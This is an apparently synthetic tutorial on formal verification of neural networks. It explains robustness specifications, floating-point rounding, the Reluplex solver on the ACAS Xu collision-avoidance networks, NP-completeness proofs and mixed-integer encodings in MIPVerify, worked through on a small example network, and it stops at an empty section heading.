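# Formal verification of neural networks: optimisation and interval methods, and how verifiers fail

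## What a verifier has to prove, and the arithmetic it runs in

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about its outputs, and looks for either a proof of the statement or an input that breaks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) says the field started with networks that act as controllers in autonomous systems. Work on image classifiers came later and introduced the best-known statement to prove, which is that a small change to an image cannot change its label.

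That statement may well be false for an ordinary network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that well-chosen changes to an image, too small for a person to see, could switch a classifier's prediction almost at will. The paper named the altered images *adversarial examples*. Other networks, including some with a different number of layers or different training data, also misclassified many of them. More than a decade later, Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem as unresolved.

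### The network and the statement

Most verification methods assume a feed-forward ReLU network, which is a chain of layers with no loops. A layer takes the list of numbers *a* from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a list of constants *b*, the biases. It then applies ReLU, the function max(0, z), to each result:

```
z = W·a + b        new a = ReLU(z)
```

The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Verification starts after training, with the weights and biases fixed. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network reduces to a single linear function for any fixed choice of which ReLUs receive positive inputs and which receive negative ones. Verification is difficult because there are so many such choices.

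Defining a "small change" requires a distance, and two are standard. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ℓ2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 but an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A radius therefore means little unless the distance is specified. The inputs within a given ℓ∞ distance of an image form a box, in which each pixel can vary independently within its own interval, while those within a given ℓ2 distance form a ball.

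A *specification* consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in that region. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as ∀x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), where P describes the region and Q the condition. A *counterexample* is an input that satisfies P but whose output fails Q. *Robustness* is the specification that all inputs within distance ε of a given input receive the same class as that input.

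Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, checks robustness through the *margin*, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Robustness holds if, for every rival, the margin stays positive over the region. A verifier can therefore check whether the minimum margin is above zero. It does not need to find the exact minimum, because a proven positive lower bound is enough.

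Definitions vary slightly between papers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, accept a margin of exactly zero, so a tie passes. From here on, a tie counts as a failure. Cordeiro and colleagues also give a version without classes, in which the output vector may move by at most some small δ. This requirement is different because two nearly equal scores can swap order, changing the predicted class, even when the output moves by less than δ.

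### Why a failed search proves nothing

Trying every input is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that if each MNIST pixel may take just two values, the region holds 2⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10²³⁶. People usually attack the network instead. An attack starts from the given image, uses the gradient to find the direction in pixel space in which the margin falls fastest, takes a step that way without leaving the region, and repeats. If the margin drops below zero, the attack has found a counterexample and the specification is false. If it doesn't, the region may still contain a counterexample that the attack missed.

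*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a re-examination of nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them had only spoiled the gradients that attacks depend on, and attacks adapted to this got past all seven. Researchers later evaluated thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020, and broke all of them.

This can happen even when nobody has built a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. Standard attacks failed against their three convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture) because numerical instability made the computed gradients zero. The networks still scored above zero for robustness when the attacker could change the image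 without limit. Such an attacker can turn an empty bubble into a filled one, so the score could only reflect the weakness of the attack. The attack found adversarial examples once Mahmood and colleagues changed the function it minimises.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier reports a specification as proved, refuted or unknown. It is *sound* if it never reports a false specification as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove every true one.

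Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues observe, an attack is complete if it reports "proved" whenever it finds no counterexample. Every true specification passes because it has no counterexamples, but many false ones pass too.

Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a *relaxation*, a simpler set or function that contains all the network's true behaviours and possibly others. If every behaviour in the relaxation is safe, the network is safe. If one is unsafe, the real network may never show it, in which case the verifier has to return "unknown" or try a finer relaxation. In practice, complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they run out of time.

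The answers also differ in how much trust they demand. A refutation comes with a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on it. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, rely on this. When two tools disagree, report Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool that claims a violation carries the burden of proof, and it wins exactly if its counterexample works. There is no equally cheap test for the opposite claim, since running the network on more inputs would just be another search. (The vocabulary of the tools can confuse a newcomer here. A query in VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, describes the counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" is the good news: no such input exists.)

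### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and a single output that is already a margin:

```
x1, x2 in [-1, 1]
z1 = x1 + x2          z2 = x1 - x2
a1 = ReLU(z1)         a2 = ReLU(z2)
f  = 2.5 - a1 - a2
```

The inputs and the hidden layer match the start of the worked example in Singh and colleagues, whose network has one more hidden layer. One can read f as the score of one class, fixed at 2.5, minus the score of a rival class, a1 + a2. The region is the ℓ∞ box of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), and f = 2.5 at that point. The specification is that f stays positive over the whole square. Each verification method described later is applied to this same network, so their answers can be compared.

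The margin f is lowest where a1 + a2 is highest. Over the square, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, so both are *unstable neurons*, meaning ReLUs whose input can have either sign. That leaves four cases:

- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. Both ReLUs pass their input through, and a1 + a2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0. Only a1 survives, and a1 + a2 = x1 + x2, again at most 2.
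- z1 < 0 and z2 ≥ 0. Only a2 survives, and a1 + a2 = x1 − x2, at most 2.
- z1 < 0 and z2 < 0. Both are zero.

The sum never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 along the edge x1 = 1. The true minimum of f is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the specification holds. If the constant were 1.9, the specification would be false. One counterexample would be (1, 0), where a1 = a2 = 1 and f = −0.1.

Two features of this toy example carry over to real networks. First, neurons may not reach their maximums together. Here a1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and a2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so a method that doesn't track this connection will overestimate the sum. Second, the number of cases can grow exponentially. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

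### Floating-point numbers

The calculation above used real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which consist of a *significand* with a fixed number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two whose *exponent* sets the scale. One bit holds the sign. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the usual default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries, is a 32-bit format. Specialised chips may use 16 bits or even 8.

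| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Gap just above 1 | First whole number it cannot hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 5 | 10 | about 0.001 | 2,049 |
| 16-bit (BFloat16, from Google) | 8 | 7 | about 0.008 | 257 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 8 | 23 | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,777,217 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 11 | 52 | about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

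Normal numbers have a leading 1 that is not stored, so the 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits and the 64-bit format has 53. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers grow. In the 32-bit format, the gap is 2⁻²³ just above 1 and doubles at each power of two. It reaches 2 at 2²⁴, so the format cannot represent odd integers above that point.

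When an exact result falls between two numbers in the format, the machine rounds it to the nearer one. If the result lies exactly halfway, the standard rule picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0 ("ties to even"). The relative error of one operation is at most 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant binary digits, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32 bits, as long as the result is neither too large for the format nor extremely close to zero.

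In 32-bit floating point, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the first sum lies halfway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and the tie rule rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64 bits every step is exact and the answer is 1, but the same error occurs with 2⁵³ in place of 2²⁴. The order of the operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32 bits. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ.

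The effect does not require huge numbers. It appears in the example network at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 × 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000018), both of which the 32-bit format holds exactly. The point lies on the edge x1 = 1, so in real arithmetic f is 0.5. In 32 bits, z1 = 1 + 3 × 2⁻²⁴ falls halfway between two neighbours and rounds up to 1 + 4 × 2⁻²⁴. The other neuron, z2 = 1 − 3 × 2⁻²⁴, needs no rounding, because the gaps just below 1 are half as wide as those just above it. Subtracting a1 and then a2 from 2.5 gives 0.5 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.49999994, which is lower than the minimum found by hand. If the program adds a1 and a2 first, the sum rounds to exactly 2 and f comes out as 0.5. Whether the computed f is at least 0.5 therefore depends on the order of operations, but the specification f > 0 holds either way, with a margin of about 0.5.

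Rounding can also break a function's mathematical properties. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating point it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.0000029.

### The real-number network and the deployed network

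One set of weights thus defines at least two functions. The *real-number network* is computed without rounding. The *deployed network* is what a particular machine computes, with that machine's precision and order of operations, and on some machines the order can change between runs. Szász and colleagues also note that a deployed network accepts only inputs that its number format can represent, and that its weights may differ from the intended ones because many numbers, such as 0.1, have no exact binary form.

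Most verifiers reason about a network that uses exact real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. The verifier's own calculations can also introduce rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) says that earlier verification research rarely discussed either problem. A claim that a verifier is sound therefore needs to specify which network it applies to. A verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still issue a *false certificate*, a claim of robustness for an input that has a counterexample on the deployed network.

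The competition's organisers test counterexamples on a deployed network, by running it in a standard software package, onnxruntime, whereas many of the competing proofs concern the real-number network. The first version of VNN-LIB had no way to specify which was meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires each query to declare either a number format that the network file supports, such as 32-bit floating point, or the type "real". A user who declares "real" permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that its answer may be wrong for the network that actually runs.

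## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that alerts pilots to the risk of a midair collision. By 2017 engineers were developing a newer system, ACAS X, and a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises the aircraft which way to turn. ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained a set of neural networks to replace the table. The networks needed less than three megabytes.

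Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their new verifier, Reluplex, on the ACAS Xu networks. Until then, dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier certification work had relied on tests, including 1.5 million simulated encounters.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second.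 The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

### From a property to a search

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks, which the field knows as properties 1 to 10. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not answer "clear of conflict". As inequalities:

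```
distance to intruder (feet)            1500 <= rho <= 1800
angle to intruder (radians)            -0.06 <= theta <= 0.06
intruder's relative heading (radians)  psi >= 3.10
own speed (feet per second)            v_own >= 980
intruder's speed (feet per second)     v_int >= 960
required: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means that the two aircraft fly in opposite directions. At these speeds they close 1,800 feet in under a second, so the property is a weak requirement.

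To prove the property, a verifier searches for a counterexample. It keeps the input region unchanged and negates the requirement, which adds four linear inequalities, so the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most the score for each of the other four advisories. If no input satisfies all the inequalities, the property holds.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Such a solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised solver for some area of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. An ordinary SMT solver can express a ReLU as a choice between two cases, "z ≥ 0 and a = z" or "z ≤ 0 and a = 0". But it then tends to enumerate the combinations of cases, and an ACAS Xu network may have 2³⁰⁰ of them.

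Reluplex postpones the choice by treating the input z and the output a of each ReLU as separate variables, a *ReLU pair*, and at first ignoring the rule that connects them. This leaves linear equations (one per neuron) and bounds on variables, which the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, can solve.

Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The equations express some of the variables, called *basic* variables, in terms of the rest, and the algorithm can directly change only the rest. When a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex rearranges an equation to swap its role (a *pivot*) with that of a non-basic variable that has room to move. It then sets the variable that was out of bounds to a permitted value. This may push another variable out of bounds, which simplex corrects in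 the same way. If a basic variable is out of bounds and nothing it depends on can move in the right direction, the constraints have no solution.

Katz and colleagues added rules for the ReLU pairs. The whole loop runs as follows:

1. Bring every variable within its bounds, using the simplex steps.
2. Look for a pair in which a differs from max(0, z). If there is none, the current values describe a real run of the network, and the input is a counterexample.
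3. Repair a broken pair by changing z to match a, or a to match z, and return to step 1.
4. If the same pair has already needed five repairs, split the problem in two, with z ≥ 0 in one half and z ≤ 0 in the other, and solve both.

The threshold is five because that value worked well in the experiments. Many of the ReLUs never need splitting, because only troublesome pairs reach the threshold.

### The same search on the example network

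In the example network, a counterexample needs a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and a1 and a2 in [0, 2]. One possible run starts like this:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a1 + a2 is below 2.5 |
| Raise a1 + a2 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | both pairs |
| Set z1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | z2 and a2 differ |
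| Set z2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | z1 and a1 differ |
| Set a1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | z2 and a2 differ |
| Set z2 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | z1 and a1 differ |

The repairs make no progress because, once x1 is at its limit, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 = 2, while a1 + a2 has to be 2.5. Each repair only moves the 0.5 discrepancy from one neuron to the other. After five repairs to the same pair, Reluplex splits, say on z1.

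If z1 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0 and a1 + a2 is at most 2, which is a contradiction for any value of z2. If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 = x1 + x2, but a2 can still take a value inconsistent with z2, so the repairs fail again and Reluplex splits on z2. The calculation by hand already covered both resulting cases and showed that the sum is at most 2 in each. All three branches therefore end in contradiction, so no counterexample exists and the specification is proved, with one case fewer than by hand.

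With the constant 1.9 in place of 2.5, the same procedure can find a counterexample without splitting. It raises a1 to 1.9 and sets z1 to the same value, which moves the input to (1, 0.9) and makes z2 equal to 0.1. It then sets a2 to 0.1, which satisfies every constraint and gives f = −0.1.

Two further techniques speed up Reluplex. The first is to keep tightening the bounds on its variables. Once the bounds show that some z cannot change sign, that ReLU becomes linear and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, all the others had become linear. The second technique, *conflict analysis*, comes from ordinary SAT solvers, programs that look for an assignment satisfying a true-or-false formula. If, after eight nested splits, Reluplex finds a contradiction that was already unavoidable after the fifth, it can undo splits eight, seven and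 six at once, without trying their other halves.

Katz and colleagues prove that these rules are sound and complete for the real-number network. The proof does not cover rounding errors in their program, which uses 64-bit floating point because a run can need millions of pivots and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Most of their experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say that these checks raise confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness.

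### Results in 2017, and the time allowed in 2025

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries, all of which had a solution, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three almost instantly and ran out of time on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Two of the four SMT solvers solved two queries each and the other two solved none.

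The ten properties were harder:

| Property | Outcome in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
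| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |
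| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong to forbid this. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a defect in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

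Katz and colleagues also checked robustness around five inputs of one network, at five ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest radius and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at the largest. Around another input, the network was robust at radius 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05 and above.

Verifying ACAS Xu once justified a run of several days, but it is now a routine item among the 25 benchmarks of the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance, so the whole set fits into six hours. In 2017 a single proof of property 1 took 2.7 hours on average, more than eighty times that limit. The comparison is loose, because today's tools run on newer machines,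 some with graphics processors, and can still run out of time on some instances.

### Marabou and the reuse of conflicts

The direct descendant of Reluplex is Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a re-implementation from scratch, with its own linear-programming engine where Reluplex had adapted an existing one. (Marabou can also write down its reasoning as a proof object, a record that a separate program can check.)

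*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou's conflict analysis beyond a single run. People usually run a verifier more than once. To find the largest radius at which an input is robust, for instance, they try one radius after another on the same network, and the verifier normally starts from scratch each time. In the paper's method, whenever Marabou proves that some combination of ReLU states cannot occur in a counterexample, it stores that combination as a *conflict* for later runs.

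In the version of the example network with the constant 1.9, a counterexample needs a1 + a2 ≥ 1.9. If both neurons are inactive, the sum is zero, so "z1 inactive and z2 inactive" is a conflict. The specification is false over the full square but true over the smaller square of radius 0.9, which a user might try next. The conflict still applies there, because shrinking the region cannot create new counterexamples. As soon as the new search sets z1 to inactive, it can set z2 to active without calculating anything.

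Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts only when the new query's input region and set of violating outputs both lie inside the old query's. Reuse in the other direction is unsound, since a conflict learned at radius 0.9 may be false at radius 1. At every step of the search, a SAT solver compares the current ReLU states with all the inherited conflicts, then either rejects the branch or infers further states.

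Elsaleh and colleagues tried this on three tasks: finding the robustness radius, splitting an input region into parts, and finding a smallest set of input features that determines the prediction. The best speedup was 1.9 times. This helps when running thousands of related queries, but the number of cases in a single hard query can still grow exponentially.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete, which gives a theoretical reason to expect such growth. The problem they considered is whether, given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, some input satisfies all the constraints. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in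 NP also translates into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

They translated the standard NP-complete problem 3-SAT into this question. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (x1 or not x2 or x3), and the task is to make every clause true at once by setting each variable to true or false. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not x2" becomes 1 − x2, and the number of true parts in the clause is

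```
s = x1 + (1 - x2) + x3
```

The clause is true if s, the number of its true literals, is at least 1. One ReLU is enough to compute min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds these values over all m clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to be m. Without the cap at 1, a clause with three true literals could make up for two clauses with none.

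The argument so far assumes that each input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every number in between. Setting all the inputs to 1/2 gives s = 1.5 for every clause, so every formula passes, even those that no true-or-false assignment satisfies. The network therefore needs an extra part that rules out intermediate values.

The one that Katz and colleagues proposed does not do so. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for some very small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that x = 2ε gives 0 and so passes the test. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. They replaced the formula with

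```
ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2
```

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring it to be zero repairs the proof. Katz and colleagues corrected the same error in a different way in a later version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the counterexample as the short proof, but had not shown that its numbers can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of ReLU states, with one bit per ReLU. Once the states are fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can, in polynomial time, find a matching input or show that there is none. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

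Simplifying the network in other ways hardly helps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an extended version of the same work, show that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output, the same shape as the example network. For a formula with n variables, they use the output

```
y = (sum over variables of |x - 1/2|) - (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 - s))
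```

and ask whether y can equal n/2 with every input between 0 and 1. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second is zero only if every clause is true. This takes 2n + m hidden neurons. In a separate construction they show that hardness also survives if all weights and biases come from just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether a specification holds is co-NP-complete. Every false specification therefore has a short refutation, but if NP and co-NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some true specifications have no short proof of any kind.

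*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that it is hard even to approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example within a guaranteed factor. The proof is a reduction from Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Earlier theorems had established that the size of the smallest cover is hard to approximate well. A fast method can therefore give valid lower bounds on the distance, but it cannot guarantee that they are close to the true distance for every network.

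### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks. The networks in these proofs encode logical formulas on purpose, and nobody obtains such weights by training on aircraft data. (They do have a use in testing. For the 2025 competition, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random formulas with known answers, half of them satisfiable, and turned them into networks, so that a verifier's mistakes would show.)

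The ACAS Xu results show how far a trained network can be from the worst case. With 300 ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits in total over the 41 networks for which it proved property 1, and the average depth of nested splits was at most 69 for every property. Reluplex was still slow, but from the theorem alone there was no reason to expect an answer at all.

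Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out a verifier for ReLU networks that is sound, complete and runs in polynomial time on every input. A sound verifier must therefore either answer "unknown" for some true specifications or take a very long time on some networks. Sälzer and Lange add that practically relevant classes of networks with fast exact verification are unlikely to exist, because it takes so little to make the problem hard. None of these results gives a network size at which verification stops working, so that has to be found by experiment.

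The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. A larger region leaves more neurons unstable, which probably explains most of the difference between 6 seconds and four hours in the robustness tests. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University used this effect to create another benchmark for the 2025 competition. Their tool Relusplitter, as Kaulen and colleagues describe it, takes an existing problem, such as one from ACAS Xu, and rewrites the network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. This makes the specification harder to verify without changing whether it is true.

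## MIPVerify: robustness as a mixed-integer optimisation problem

Reluplex is a solver written specifically for ReLU networks. An alternative is to translate the network into a form that a general optimisation program can solve. In the comparison by Katz and colleagues, one such program, Gurobi, failed on most of the queries. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake also used Gurobi in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), but reported speeds two to three orders of magnitude higher than those of Reluplex. Much of the speed of their tool, MIPVerify, comes from calculations it makes before the main search starts.

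### Linear programmes with yes-or-no variables

A linear programme is the problem of finding the smallest value of a linear expression, such as 2.5 − a1 − a2, when the variables must satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. In a *mixed-integer* linear programme (MILP), some of the variables must also be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent a yes-or-no choice, which is enough to describe a ReLU.

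Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then a = max(0, z) is equivalent to

```
a ≥ 0        a ≤ u·δ
a ≥ z        a ≤ z - l·(1 - δ)        δ = 0 or 1
```

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and since a ≥ 0, z must be non-negative. The remaining inequality, a ≤ u, holds anyway. If δ = 0, the inequality a ≤ u·δ becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0 and z cannot be positive. The last inequality becomes a ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is never below l. So δ is 1 when the neuron is active (z > 0) and 0 when it is inactive (z < 0), and it can take either value at z = 0.

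For the example network, where l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, the whole programme is:

```
minimise    f = 2.5 - a1 - a2
subject to  -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1            -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
            z1 = x1 + x2           z2 = x1 - x2
            a1 ≥ 0                 a2 ≥ 0
            a1 ≥ z1                a2 ≥ z2
            a1 ≤ 2·δ1              a2 ≤ 2·δ2
            a1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 - δ1)   a2 ≤ z2 + 2·(1 - δ2)
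            δ1, δ2 = 0 or 1
```

A MILP solver usually begins by dropping the last line and letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary linear programme, a relaxation of the original. The two upper limits on a are then loosest when they are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), and together they amount to one straight line:

```
a ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l)        here: a ≤ z/2 + 1
```

On a graph of a against z, this line and the two lower limits enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU. In the example, adding the upper limits on a1 and a2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The minimum of f in the relaxation is therefore −0.5. The solver may find it at x = (1, 0), with δ1 = δ2 = 0.75 and a1 = a2 = 1.5. The real network gives a1 = a2 = 1 and f = 0.5 at that input, so this solution is not a counterexample, but a verifier that stopped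 here would have to return "unknown".

The solver then uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem by fixing one δ to 0 and to 1, and computes a new bound for each half. With δ1 = 0, a1 is zero and a2 is at most 2, so f is at least 0.5. With δ1 = 1, a1 equals z1, but the bound stays at −0.5 because the relaxation still allows a2 to be 1 at the corner (1, 1), where z2 is 0. Splitting this half on δ2 leaves two linear cases, each with a minimum of 0.5. After five linear programmes, the solver finds a minimum margin of 0.5, which matches the calculation by hand. It finishes the same three cases that Reluplex closed.

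MIPVerify can also search for the nearest adversarial example by minimising the distance from the original input while requiring a wrong answer. In the version of the example with the constant 1.9, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.95, because a square of radius r allows a1 + a2 to reach 2r. The ℓ∞ distance keeps the programme linear, while the ℓ2 distance makes the objective quadratic and requires a different type of solver.

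### Why the limits on each neuron matter

The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but the tightness of the relaxation depends heavily on them. At z = 0 a ReLU outputs 0, while the triangle allows anything up to −u·l/(u − l), which is 1 for limits of −2 and 2. If the limits on z1 and z2 were −10 and 10, the triangle would allow up to 5, and the relaxed minimum margin of the example would fall from −0.5 to −8.5. The final answer would still be 0.5, but on a large network a weak bound makes the solver split many more cases before it can discard them.

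As in Reluplex, tight limits also settle the sign of some neurons outright, and these need no δ.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten the limits first, in stages. Interval arithmetic, which computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before, is fast but loose in deep layers. If it does not settle a neuron's sign, MIPVerify solves linear programmes for that neuron's minimum and maximum. It stops refining once the sign is settled, because a tighter limit would not change the encoding. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a third stage, which runs a full MILP search for the neuron but stops it early, and the unfinished search still yields a valid limit.

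The tool also excludes from its main search any rival class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class, because such a class can never have the highest score.

To measure what these steps contribute, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time, on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The complete tool took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Skipping interval arithmetic and going straight to linear programmes raised the average to 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits for all valid images instead of only those within the radius, as earlier MILP verifiers had done, raised it to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation shared by all images. Most of those verifiers had also used symmetric limits, −M and M. For a neuron with limits of −0.1 and 2, this increases the triangle's excess at z = 0 from about 0.1 to 1. Using symmetric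 limits raised the average time to 4,598 seconds.

### What MIPVerify could decide

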